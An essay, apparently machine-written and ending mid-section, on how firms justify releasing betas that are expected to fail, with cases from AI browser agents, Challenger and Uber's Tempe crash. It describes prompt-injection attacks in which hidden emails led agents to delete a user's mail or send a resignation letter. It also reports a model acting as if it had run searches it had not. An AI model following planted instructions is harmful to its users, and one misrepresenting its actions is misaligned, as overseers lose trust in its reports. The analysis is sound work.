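# How organizations justify expected first failures in public betas

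## What a public beta is and when its first failure is expected

A public beta is a release of an unfinished system to people outside the firm that built it, partly to find its faults. Software companies have run betas for decades, and most of the faults users find are only a nuisance. But firms have also run public betas of systems that steer cars or act inside a person's email account, knowing that some early harm was likely. Whether a firm's reasons for going ahead hold up depends a good deal on what it foresaw and who had agreed to take the risk.

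In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic offered 1,000 paying subscribers a Chrome extension that let its model, Claude, read pages, click buttons and fill in forms for them. The company already knew the extension had a serious fault called prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the model may follow them as if the user had written them. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, in which attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new defences and 11.2% with them. In one early test, an email posing as a message from an employer asked for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted the user's emails without checking. Anthropic still released the extension, but only to a small group, and advised them to keep it away from financial, legal and medical sites. It justified the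 release by saying that internal testing cannot reproduce how people really browse or what attacks they meet.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, replied the same day. Willison (2025) accepted Anthropic's 11.2% figure but called it "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release such a tool without complete protection. He also noted that the figure came from an autonomous mode that Anthropic did not recommend; by default, users had to approve each site and each risky action.

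### Betas, previews and staged rollouts

A public beta sits between a closed test and a finished product. In a closed test, the firm picks the testers, usually its own staff or a few customers who have accepted special terms, and can reach all of them if something goes wrong. The firm sells a finished product as ready, with the usual promises of support, a stage the industry calls general availability. Google's *What are software testing phases and GA?* describes an alpha as a limited test, typically by invitation, and a beta as ready for broader customer testing, usually without a service-level agreement (a contractual promise about reliability). People who never chose to use a public beta may also be exposed to it, which seldom happens in a closed test.

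Firms usually call a public beta of an AI model or product a "preview", though they also say "research preview" or "experiment". OpenAI called its web-browsing agent Operator an early research preview, and ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* noted that Google and Microsoft were keeping their agents in preview too. But "preview" can also refer to a closed test. In June 2026 OpenAI began releasing its GPT-5.6 models with what it called, in a statement that Willison quotes, a limited preview, and only a small group of trusted partners took part.

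A staged rollout is a release to successively larger groups, with a decision before each enlargement. That decision is essential, because a firm that would not delay the next stage whatever it learned is only releasing the product in instalments. Anthropic used a staged rollout for its browser extension. In November 2025 it moved the extension "from research preview to beta" and opened it to every subscriber on its Max plan, after new safeguards and a new model had cut the success rate of an automated attacker to 1.4%. The company added that even 1% was a meaningful risk. GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) reports that in late August 2026 the company ended the beta and declared the extension generally available on all paid plans. OpenAI had followed the same pattern with its GPT-3 language model. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes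 private betas first, then a waiting list, which the company dropped once it was more confident that it could detect misuse.

### How the beta label wore out

The Jargon File, an old glossary of programmers' slang, traces "alpha" and "beta" to checkpoints in IBM's product cycle in the early 1960s. An alpha test covered single components, and a beta test was the first test of the whole system. An earlier version traces the terms further back, to A-, B- and C-tests for hardware. The C-test was the closest to a modern beta, with engineers trying out early samples of the production design. Chen, in *Windows Confidential*, recalls that alpha builds never left the building and beta builds went only to a few trusted testers, before the internet made both words less meaningful.

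Google did much to devalue the beta label. Gmail carried it for more than five years, and the Los Angeles Times, in *Why Google Buzz isn’t labeled ‘beta’ and why it sort of is anyway* (2010), credited the company with popularizing the term. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, told investors that the label was "kind of an arbitrary thing", according to a news article that a reader reposted to a programmers' mailing list as *matplotlib and google*. The Associated Press, in *Gmail drops 'beta' label to woo business customers* (2009), reported that the word had been putting businesses off. Google removed it from Gmail in July 2009, and the change did not mark a milestone in development. A Google spokesperson told Torrens (2009), in *Google Apps Gets Serious, Drops Beta Tag*, that the company had its own definition of beta, essentially "products meeting very high internal standards".

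A vague beta label is a more serious problem on a car than on a mail service. In *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, Millar and Heppner (2023) object to what they call Tesla's perpetual beta. For years the owner's manual has marked many of the car's automated driving features as beta, while customers use them on public roads. Millar and Heppner doubt that drivers understand their part in a test. It would be surprising if they did, since "beta" once meant "expect this to break," but Gmail kept the label for five years while millions relied on it daily.

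### Four grades of foresight

The beta label reveals little about what a firm expects, so we have to look directly at what the firm knows. The moral question changes with how much it knows.

Some failures are merely possible, since any new system might go wrong in a way that nobody has imagined. In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) read the impact statements in 35 papers from a large machine-learning conference. They found authors who equated harm with harm to a company or with mass disaster, and who overlooked groups that their work might affect. They also cite David Collingridge's dilemma, which is that nobody can foresee the need to change a technology while it is young and easy to change, and by the time the need is clear, change has become expensive. When a merely possible failure occurs, the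 issue is whether the firm was diligent. It has a good defense if it looked for problems where a careful firm would look and asked the people who might be affected.

A firm can also be nearly sure that something will go wrong without knowing what. OpenAI prepared for people to use GPT-3 for political disinformation. It later stopped hundreds of actors who were misusing the model, many for purposes it had not anticipated or had not expected to be so common, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. A thorough search beforehand is not a sufficient defence in this case, because the firm knows that its search has missed something. It also has to show that it can notice an unfamiliar failure quickly, while the damage is still small and reversible.

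Other failures are of a known kind. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) concedes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In one of the company's tests, an automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the browser agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. A firm that can describe a failure this precisely can also describe it to the people at risk and try to estimate how often it will occur. It is then fair to ask whether this particular benefit is worth this particular harm, and whether the people who may be harmed have agreed to the risk. A general notice that the product may make mistakes tells them much less than the firm could.

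A failure is hardest to defend when it is of a known kind and a remedy is available. Suppose Anthropic had shipped its extension without the defence that stopped the mailbox attack. It could hardly have said that it needed to learn, since it already knew both the fault and the fix. It would have had to justify leaving the defence out, for example by citing its cost or what it would have made worse.

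What counts as an "available" remedy is open to interpretation, however. Anthropic had no complete defence against prompt injection, but it had blunt ones. It blocked financial sites outright, and it could have removed the autonomous mode or waited another six months. Willison's objection treats not releasing as a remedy, but then every known failure has an available remedy and the distinction disappears. It seems more useful to call a remedy available if the firm could apply it and still have something worth testing, and to expect the firm to explain why it rejected the blunter options. A failure's grade can also change during a beta. The first report of an unknown fault makes it known, and a patch makes it preventable, so an excuse that was valid at release may no longer be valid a few months later.

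### Foreseeing a harm and intending it

A person intends a harm when it is their aim or a means to their aim. One test is whether their plan would fail if the harm did not occur. A torturer's plan would fail, but a dentist who expects the patient to be sore afterwards would be pleased to hear there was no pain. Philosophers use this distinction in the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits a harm as a side effect that it would forbid as a means, provided the good achieved is in proportion. By the test above, a firm that releases a browser agent foresees that some users may lose their emails but does not intend it.

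Betas complicate the matter because finding faults is part of their purpose. Anthropic hoped that its pilot would uncover real examples of unsafe behaviour that it could use to train its models, so it wanted to see any failures that occurred. But a firm can want to see failures without wanting the harm they cause. Engineers learn nearly as much from an attack that a user catches at the confirmation screen as from one that empties the inbox, and a firm that would be just as glad of the near miss does not intend the loss. A firm that learns only from completed harms, because it built nothing to catch them earlier, is in a weaker position.

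A release can be wrong even if the organization did not intend the failure. A motorist who speeds past a school does not mean to hit anyone, but we still call the speeding reckless, and how reckless it is depends on how likely the motorist was to hit someone.

### The arithmetic of a first failure

Let $p$ be the chance that a single use of the system ends in the harmful failure, and $n$ the number of uses. One use passes safely with chance $1-p$. If the uses are independent, all of them pass safely with chance $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one failure is

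$$1-(1-p)^n$$

and the expected number of failures is $np$. With a one-in-a-million failure and a million uses, the expected number is 1 and the chance of seeing at least one is about 63%. With ten million uses the expected number is 10 and a first failure is all but certain. The chance passes one half when $np$ reaches about 0.7. From there on the harm is an expected failure, meaning one that the firm had reason, before release, to think more likely than not at the planned scale.

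Anthropic's 11.2% is the share of deliberate attacks that succeeded, and $p$ is that share multiplied by the fraction of ordinary tasks that contain an attack. The tests can't measure that fraction because every one of them included an attack. If each of the 1,000 users set ten tasks a day for a month, they would set 300,000 tasks. At least one successful attack would then be more likely than not if roughly one task in 48,000 contained an attack. Users who read their confirmation screens would lower the risk.

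Often a firm has no failure rate to work from, because its tests came up clean. A clean record still puts a ceiling on $p$. If $n$ tests show no failure, the highest rate that remains plausible at the 95% level is the one at which so lucky a run would have had only a 5% chance. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and solving for small $p$ gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Take a firm that has run 100,000 test conversations without a single harmful failure. That record is compatible with a rate of up to 3 in 100,000, or 30 per million, and hence with 300 failures in the first 10 million public conversations. The true rate may be far lower, even zero. But the tests cannot rule out the 300.

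Combining the two formulas shows that a firm needs about 4.3 clean tests for every public use to show, at the 95% level, that a first failure is less likely than not over those uses. For 10 million conversations, that means 43 million clean tests. Few firms could test on that scale, so for a popular product a clean test record will almost never show that a first failure is unlikely.

The ceiling of $3/n$ also assumes that public use resembles the tests, but attackers in particular behave differently. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack on the company's original test succeeded against its Opus 5 model, even without the additional safeguards. The company then replaced that test with a harder one written with professional attackers, and 3.8% of the attacks that reached the same model succeeded. Adding the safeguards brought the figure back to zero, but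 that result, like the first, applies only to one test. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, explain that a failure probability belongs to a model together with a specified range of inputs, so $p$ changes when the inputs change.

A model may behave well in a small beta and still fail once it handles billions of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate this risk that goes somewhat further than counting failures. The researchers measured how probable a bad answer was for each test query, even when the model gave a good one. They then used the ten riskiest queries to work out how the worst risk grows with the number of queries, and extended the trend. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the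 true risk. Such forecasts can warn a developer, but they are too imprecise to support a promise to users.

OpenAI tried a more direct method, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the bad ones. For GPT-5.4 they forecast 5.5 replies with disallowed self-harm content per 100,000 and later observed 3.7. They revised the forecasts after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. At the forecast rate, ten million replies would contain 550 such failures, so a firm with this forecast cannot call the first one a surprise. The method did much worse on a fault in which the model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per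 100,000 and the observed rate was 35.2. The method is also likely to miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations. By the formula above, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing it, and the first 10 million public conversations have a 63% chance.

Language-model previews thus have a tiny $p$ and an enormous $n$. Developers open them to so many people that a fault too rare for any test to catch may still do harm hundreds of times. Uber's self-driving programme ran far fewer machines, but it ran them on public roads among people who had not agreed to take part, and in 2018 one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In a first-in-human drug trial, $n$ may be a handful of paid volunteers and $p$ is largely a guess, so the investigators plan for the first injury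 before anyone takes a dose.

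## How to tell a justification from a rationalization

Anthropic said that it released its browser extension because internal testing cannot reproduce how people really browse. That may be the real reason, or the company may have wanted a product on the market and settled on the argument about testing afterwards. The statement would read the same either way, so we need evidence beyond its wording to tell which is true.

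### Two kinds of reason

A justification is a reason that supports a decision but could have counted against it if the facts had been different. A rationalization is a reason someone gives to defend a decision they had already made and that no likely fact would have changed. Anthropic's reason for releasing the extension is a justification if the company would have kept the extension in-house had its internal tests closely matched real browsing. It is a rationalization if the company would have released the extension regardless of what its tests could reproduce.

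*Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016) describes how one person rationalizes. The person favours a conclusion because of something that isn't evidence for it, such as self-interest, and the same thing then skews their search for reasons. In the paper's example, Dana buys a newspaper and gets a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill. She keeps it, telling herself that a man who can't count change shouldn't be selling newspapers, that some of his papers were wet last week, and that nearly everyone does the same. If she had seen someone else keep the money, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

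Two questions help expose such a case. The first is whether Dana would have stayed as confident without these particular reasons, either by finding others or by giving up on reasons altogether. The second is whether she would have thought the reasons good enough if she had not wanted the $20. Schwitzgebel and Ellis treat the answers as symptoms of rationalization, not a definition of it, because even determined rationalizers may drop a conclusion if they can't find a half-plausible reason for it. They add that looking for reasons after reaching a conclusion is often harmless. For example, someone who hears that ice-cream manufacturers have found that ice cream lengthens life is right to look for the flaw.

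Deliberate lies don't count as rationalizations, because a rationalizer must believe the reason at least a little. Looking for bad faith is therefore the wrong way to find rationalization. A product manager may sincerely believe that a beta is for learning from users and still be defending a launch date that nothing could have changed. People within a firm may also have different motives. Engineers may want data from the beta while the sales team wants to launch on schedule, so an outsider has to rely on the firm's records and actions.

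### Excuses that come before the act

Since at least the 1940s, criminologists have studied how offenders excuse themselves. In *Techniques of Neutralization*, Sykes and Matza (1957) set out to explain why many young offenders broke rules they seemed to accept. These offenders felt guilty when caught, admired honest people, and had firm views about whom it was acceptable to victimize. Many criminologists of the time had thought that delinquents' values were opposed to everyone else's.

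Sykes and Matza's explanation was that rules come with exceptions, and offenders stretch them. Criminal law itself allows pleas of necessity, self-defence and insanity. A delinquent extends such defences to cases that neither the law nor most other people would accept. Sykes and Matza called the results techniques of neutralization, and described five:

- Denial of responsibility: bad companions or a bad neighbourhood made me do it.
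- Denial of injury: nobody was really hurt, and the car was only "borrowed".
- Denial of the victim: the shopkeeper was a crook and deserved it. A victim who is absent or unknown is also easier to forget.
- Condemnation of the condemners: the police are corrupt and the teachers have favourites.
- Appeal to higher loyalties: I did it for my friends.

Sykes and Matza argued that rationalizations can come before an act as well as after it, and can make the act possible by quieting the offender's conscience. This bears on public betas because firms decide to release well before they do. A firm that decides in March to launch in June can spend the months between collecting reasons for its decision.

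The evidence only partly supports the theory. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which looks for the same excuses in language models' answers, cites a review of five decades of research. The reviewers concluded that neutralizations are common among offenders, but that researchers still dispute whether they cause the offence. The list of techniques has also grown. In *A Model of Neutralization Techniques*, Kaptein and van Helvoort sorted 1,251 examples from the literature into 60 types under four headings: distorting the facts, negating the norm, blaming the circumstances and hiding behind oneself.

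An organization can keep using an excuse after the person who thought of it has left. The management scholars Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand explained in 2003 how this happens, and the University of Arkansas' *Business As Usual* gives one of their examples. A national pharmacy chain found that Medicare, the American public health insurer, was wrongly refusing 10% of its claims and not correcting the errors. An official decided to submit every tenth claim twice, reasoning that the company took no more than Medicare owed it. Ashforth and Anand call the next step institutionalization, in which the practice becomes part of the routine. The clerk who typed in the duplicates did not know why they were needed. Through socialization, newcomers then learn from older colleagues to see the practice as normal. Anand remarks that the group only has to accept such a rationalization, whether or not it is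 valid.

Releasing a beta with a known fault does not necessarily break any rule, so the comparison with fraud is imperfect. But a firm on its tenth beta may well be reusing its reasons from the first, and may not have checked recently whether they still apply.

### How NASA got used to a fault

The best-known study of this kind of drift is about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, and hot gas escaped through it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that managers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, did not see at first that the joint was faulty, and did not correct it once they knew. In the end they came to accept the danger and kept flying.

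The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying how that last step came about. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers who found a problem with the O-rings would work out the cause and fix it, in one case with a heat-resistant putty that served as an extra seal. The shuttle kept coming back, so the fixes seemed to work, and NASA came to see the problem as tolerable. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which departures from a safety standard become so familiar that people stop seeing them as departures. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of her book for patient safety professionals, adds that knowledge stayed within separate parts of the organization and that staff explained away unwelcome test results.

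The night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers warned that cold could stiffen the O-rings and lead to disaster. The company at first advised NASA in writing not to launch below 53°F, but its management reversed that advice while the engineers still objected. *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, recounts that Thiokol executives and Marshall's project managers rejected the calls for a delay. The officials who made the final decision did not know about the written advice or the recent trouble with the O-rings. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known everything.

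The Commission regarded the accident as predictable and blamed managers who knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, concluded that it was a disastrous mistake, not misconduct. Both views can be right. Each decision may have looked reasonable to the people who made it, but together the decisions left them no way to discover that they were wrong. If NASA took damage as something to fix and a safe return as proof that the fix had worked, only the loss of a shuttle could have shown its managers that the risk was unacceptable. Their belief that it was acceptable had become a rationalization without anyone lying.

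The flight record was also weaker evidence than it looked. Before Challenger's last flight, shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the formula for clean tests, $3/n$, that record is compatible with a loss on as many as one flight in eight. Those flights had also all launched in warmer weather.

### Failures that no test would have caught

Vaughan's account, like most research on disasters, assumes that there were warnings to heed. Charles Perrow, another sociologist, argued in 1984 that some accidents have none. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) explains his theory through the near-meltdown of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a blocked filter tripped valves that fed the cooling system. The backup valves were closed, and a tag hanging from a switch hid the light indicating this. A relief valve then failed, but its indicator light showed that it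 had worked. Such small faults are common in any large plant, and engineers can't remove them all or foresee every way they might combine. Perrow expected accidents like this in systems where parts interact in many unfamiliar ways (complexity) and trouble spreads too fast for anyone to step in (tight coupling). He called them normal accidents, meaning inevitable rather than frequent, and did not count Challenger as one.

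Downer describes another kind of unavoidable accident, one that needs no chain of coincidences. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost an 18-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. A flight attendant died and 65 people were injured. Boeing had designed the skin so that a tear would stop at reinforcing straps. To test the design, it pressurized and depressurized a section of fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number planned for the aircraft's life, and no major cracks appeared. But the test section was new, properly glued and kept in a dry laboratory. The Aloha plane was 19 years old and imperfectly glued, and it had spent its life in warm, salty air. Tiny cracks along a row of rivets joined into one too long for the straps to stop.

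Downer calls an accident epistemic when it happens because engineers held a reasonable belief that turned out to be false. A test always leaves something out, and engineers choose what to leave out by relying on the same theories they are testing. These accidents should be more common in novel systems, which suits a firm that wants to defend a beta. If Downer is right, a firm that says no test finds everything is stating a fact about engineering.

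The same theory also limits the excuse. Downer thinks many failures, perhaps most, are avoidable, and admits that it is easy to imagine people pleading an epistemic accident to escape blame. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he attributes the 2024 blowout of a panel on an Alaska Airlines jet to a simple, preventable error. An expected failure is even harder to excuse. Nobody at Boeing expected the Aloha fuselage to tear, but Anthropic had measured, before releasing its browser extension, how often prompt injection succeeded. Downer's argument covers only the faults that Anthropic had not thought of.

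Epistemic accidents are also likely to recur, because every copy of the design contains the same mistake. In 1954 a de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner, crashed into the sea, and investigators could not work out why. The cause was metal fatigue, which brought down a second Comet four months later. The authorities stopped the flights only after the second crash, and then learned that square windows were concentrating stress at the corners. A firm that cites the limits of testing after its first failure therefore takes on an obligation to find the cause before the next one.

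### Eight reasons and the excuses they resemble

Firms that expect a release to do some harm justify it with a fairly small set of reasons. Each reason resembles an excuse that criminologists have catalogued, but can be better than that excuse.

| Reason | What the firm is claiming | Excuse it resembles | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is only a beta | The standards for finished products do not apply yet | A softer label, as when a car thief speaks of a joyride | The label can be accurate, and can change how people use the product |
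| No test finds everything | Some faults appear only in real use | Denial of responsibility: it was beyond our control | This is true of faults that no reasonable test would have caught |
| It is a rare edge case | The failure is too unusual to count against the system | Denial of injury, or "it was an exception" | Outsiders can check a failure rate and multiply it by the number of uses |
| A human is supervising | Someone is there to catch the failure | Denial of responsibility: someone else was in charge | A supervisor who is able to step in does prevent harm |
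| We warned the users | People who knew the risk accepted it | "Caveat emptor", or a gang fight as a duel between willing parties | Real consent changes who has a right to complain |
| We learn from it | The failure will make later versions safer | Postponement: a promise to do better | The firm can show what it planned to measure and what it then changed |
| People do worse | The system does less harm than the people it replaces | Pointing to worse offenders | If the system does replace those people, the comparison gives the net harm |
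| A rival would release anyway | Holding back would not prevent the harm | "Someone else will, and in a worse way" | A firm may have good evidence of what its rivals plan |

A reason's resemblance to a neutralization is very little proof that it is a rationalization. Sykes and Matza built their theory on the idea that offenders stretch genuine defences, so a genuine defence will always look something like a neutralization. Someone who pleads self-defence after a real attack uses the same words as someone who invented the attack. The resemblance can still show where a reason is likely to go wrong. "It was an exception" goes wrong when the speaker counts only one occasion, and "rare edge case" goes wrong when a firm gives the failure rate without the number of uses.

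A firm that blames a supervisor for a failure usually shares the responsibility, because it chose the supervisor and designed the task, as Uber did with the safety drivers in its test cars. This makes the excuse weaker than that of a delinquent who blames a slum neighbourhood he did not build. Comparisons with human error can also mislead, because the result depends on which people the firm chooses for the comparison. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, lists "social weighing", or comparing oneself with others, among the most common rationalizations in business. A self-driving car may look safer than the average driver, since that average includes drunk drivers, but less safe than a sober one.

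### Four tests

A firm's words alone can't show whether it is rationalizing, so the evidence has to come from what it did. Most of that evidence comes from asking whether the firm recorded its reason before the failure, stated how much harm would have stopped the release, considered a cheaper remedy, and changed anything in response to contrary evidence.

Suppose a firm makes an app for people with nut allergies. The user photographs a menu, and the app marks the dishes that probably contain nuts. In tests on 10,000 dishes, it missed nuts three times, always in a sauce. The firm plans a ten-week beta in which 2,000 people will each check about ten dishes a week. That makes about 200,000 dishes and, at that rate, 60 misses. Most users will order something else or ask the kitchen anyway, so suppose one miss in twenty leads to an allergic reaction. The firm should then expect about three reactions,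 with about a 95% chance of at least one. When the first reaction comes, the firm says that no test finds everything.

A firm's explanation is more credible if it was recorded before the launch. For example, if the engineers wrote beforehand that they had tested only printed menus and that handwritten ones might be harder, they were aware of the limits of their testing when they decided to launch. If the reason first appears in a press statement the day after the reaction, the firm may have come up with it only then. A missing record doesn't prove this, since small firms often write little down, and even an early record may have been produced for show by a firm with good lawyers.

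A stated limit is harder to produce just for show if it could realistically be reached. Suppose the firm had promised to stop the beta after five reactions. Even if its forecast was right, it would have had roughly an 18% chance of reaching five and having to stop. A promise to stop after a hundred reactions would have carried almost no risk.

An easier remedy would have been to label every dish that has a sauce "ask the kitchen". That would have dealt with all the misses the firm knew about and still left it with an app worth testing. The firm may have had a good reason not to do this, for example that users who see the warning on half the menu soon stop reading it. But if nobody at the firm raised the idea, it is hard to believe that they weighed the harm at all.

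Suppose that by the third week the miss rate is twice what it was in the tests. The firm might pause, or limit the app to printed menus. Or it might say the higher rate shows how much there is to learn, and sign up another 2,000 people. If the firm cited a low miss rate as a reason to go ahead and now cites a high one as a reason to go faster, it didn't base either decision on the miss rate.

A firm's response to contrary evidence deserves the most weight, because responding costs money. NASA could have produced a record showing that its managers had judged the O-ring risk acceptable well before the Challenger launch. But when Thiokol's engineers warned that the forecast cold made launching dangerous, managers at Thiokol and Marshall refused to delay.

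### A bad motive can come with a good argument

A self-serving motive does not make an argument false. A firm that stands to make a fortune from a release may still be right that the release will save lives. Schwitzgebel and Ellis accept that even a habitual rationalizer sometimes finds reasons that would satisfy a fair-minded person. They also warn that calling other people's reasons rationalizations can itself be a rationalization for ignoring them. Critics who dislike a company have a motive to dismiss its reasons in this way.

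The objection is correct, so each reason must also be judged on its merits, whatever the four tests show. In the allergy app example, if the first reaction came from a nut sauce, "no test finds everything" is a bad reason, however sincerely the firm believed it, because the tests had found that fault. If the reaction came from a handwritten menu, the reason may be a good one, even if the firm's lawyers thought of it the next day.

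A firm's motive still matters for two reasons. First, it affects how far outsiders should trust the facts in the firm's argument. They can check the reasoning but often not the facts, because the firm may be the only one that knows how often its system failed in testing, or what its engineers proposed and its managers turned down. Second, motive helps predict what the firm will do next. A firm that would have released its product whatever the evidence will probably keep it on the market whatever the evidence, which matters to the people who use it later.

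### "A rival would release it anyway"

The rivalry reason is unusual because its main premise concerns other firms. A firm argues that if it holds back, a rival will release a similar system at about the same time, and that system will do at least as much harm. It also claims that its own release will mostly replace the rival's rather than add to it. The firm concludes that holding back would prevent no harm, so it does nothing wrong by going ahead.

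The first premise is sometimes true. Kaptein and van Helvoort list "someone else will" among the excuses offenders use to play down a wrong. A technology firm may have much better grounds for saying it than an embezzler, who is usually guessing. When OpenAI released its Operator agent as a public preview, Google and Microsoft already had agents in preview. But it also matters when the rival would have released its product. If the rival would have been ready six months later, the firm's release adds six months of harm that nobody else would have caused.

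The premise about replacement is weaker, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let $r$ be the rate at which the rival's system fails and $q$ the rate for the firm's own. Let $s$ be the firm's share of all use once it enters the market, and let total use grow by a factor $g$ because it entered. Assuming that every failure does the same harm, the firm's release lowers the total only if

$$g\left[s\,\frac{q}{r} + (1-s)\right] < 1$$

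If the firm's system fails half as often as the rival's and accounts for half of all use, the expression in square brackets is 0.75, so the release lowers total harm only if total use grows by less than a third. When the product is of a new kind, a second well-known supplier could easily increase use by more than that. If the firm's system is no safer than the rival's, the expression is 1 and any growth in use increases total harm.

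Even when the calculation of harm favours the firm, its release may hurt different people from those the alternative would have hurt. A landlord who lets a flat with a dangerous boiler can't excuse a tenant's injury by saying that the landlord next door would have let a worse one, because he took the rent and owed that tenant a safe boiler. The comparison has some force only if the same tenant would otherwise have lived next door, in greater danger. A firm can seldom show that its users would otherwise have been in greater danger, and it can show this even less often about bystanders.

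The argument that rivals will release anyway is also somewhat circular when every firm makes it, because each firm's release confirms what the others expected. Kaptein and van Helvoort record the individual's version as "Why should I be the first?" One firm may be unable to change the outcome alone, but that means the firms need a rule that binds all of them, and a firm that sincerely makes this argument should welcome one. If it cites its rivals to defend a release and then lobbies against a common standard, it is helping to preserve the conditions it uses as an excuse.

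The rivalry reason is strongest when a firm's product really is safer than its rivals'. Entering the market then draws users away from something worse, and it may show customers and regulators that better protection is practical. This could justify a careful release, but not leaving out an available remedy, because the argument depends on the firm's product being the safer one. A firm might answer that a rival would win every customer before the remedy was ready, but it would then have to say how long the remedy would take and how it knows.

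The four tests work well when the stated reason is competition, because rivals' plans change in public. A firm that was really worried about a competitor should be able to produce a note from before the release that names the competitor and estimates its launch date. If the competitor then announces a six-month delay and the firm keeps its own date, the firm had some other reason for that date.

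## Relying on a human supervisor: Uber's fatal test drive in Tempe

When Uber tested unfinished driving software on public roads, its main protection against a crash was a person in the driver's seat. Uber called this person a vehicle operator, but the more common term is safety driver. A safety driver watches the road while the software drives and takes over when it fails. The case for such a test assumes that the software will make mistakes, some of them dangerous, that a trained and attentive person can see a dangerous mistake coming in time to correct it, and that the person in the seat will be attentive. If all three assumptions are true, the software's faults do very little harm to the public, and the engineers can still learn from them.

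At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down until about a second before the impact. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame, investigated the crash for twenty months. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's data, and its findings are relevant to each of the three premises.

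### From detection to impact

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with radars, cameras, a lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser light) and its own driving software. It was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The road was dry and the street lights were on. Herzberg was crossing from a wide median, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

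The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The software tracked her continuously from then on, but its classification of her and the path it predicted for her kept changing.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
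| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane |
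| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane |

Herzberg was walking steadily across the road all this time. Her successive positions would have shown that she was moving into the car's path, but the software never used them because it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. It treated an unknown object with no history as stationary, and it assumed by default that a vehicle or bicycle that kept its classification for a moment would follow its lane.

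Uber had also not designed its software to account for jaywalkers. The software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing elsewhere from a person's movement, but only if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

Uber must have known that people cross roads between crosswalks. Its three-week course for safety drivers included closed-track exercises with motorized dummies, some of which simulated jaywalkers. Safety drivers told the NTSB that they routinely encountered real jaywalkers, and Uber's cars had driven the Tempe loop about 50,000 times before the crash. In the grades of foresight, this counts as a failure of a known kind, which Uber had in effect relied on the safety driver to prevent.

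One and a half seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her to the right. Three tenths of a second later, that plan no longer worked, and the software detected an emergency for the first time.

### Two decisions about braking

The car then failed to brake hard, both because Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency brakes and because of how Uber had designed its own.

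Volvo sells the XC90 with a system that detects pedestrians and cyclists, warns the driver of a coming collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. Uber disabled this system whenever its own software was driving and turned it back on when a person drove. Uber and Volvo both told the NTSB that the two systems were incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each might misread the other's signals. If both systems sent braking commands at once, the car's brake module had no rule for choosing between them. But the NTSB found that Uber's software was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the factory system it replaced.

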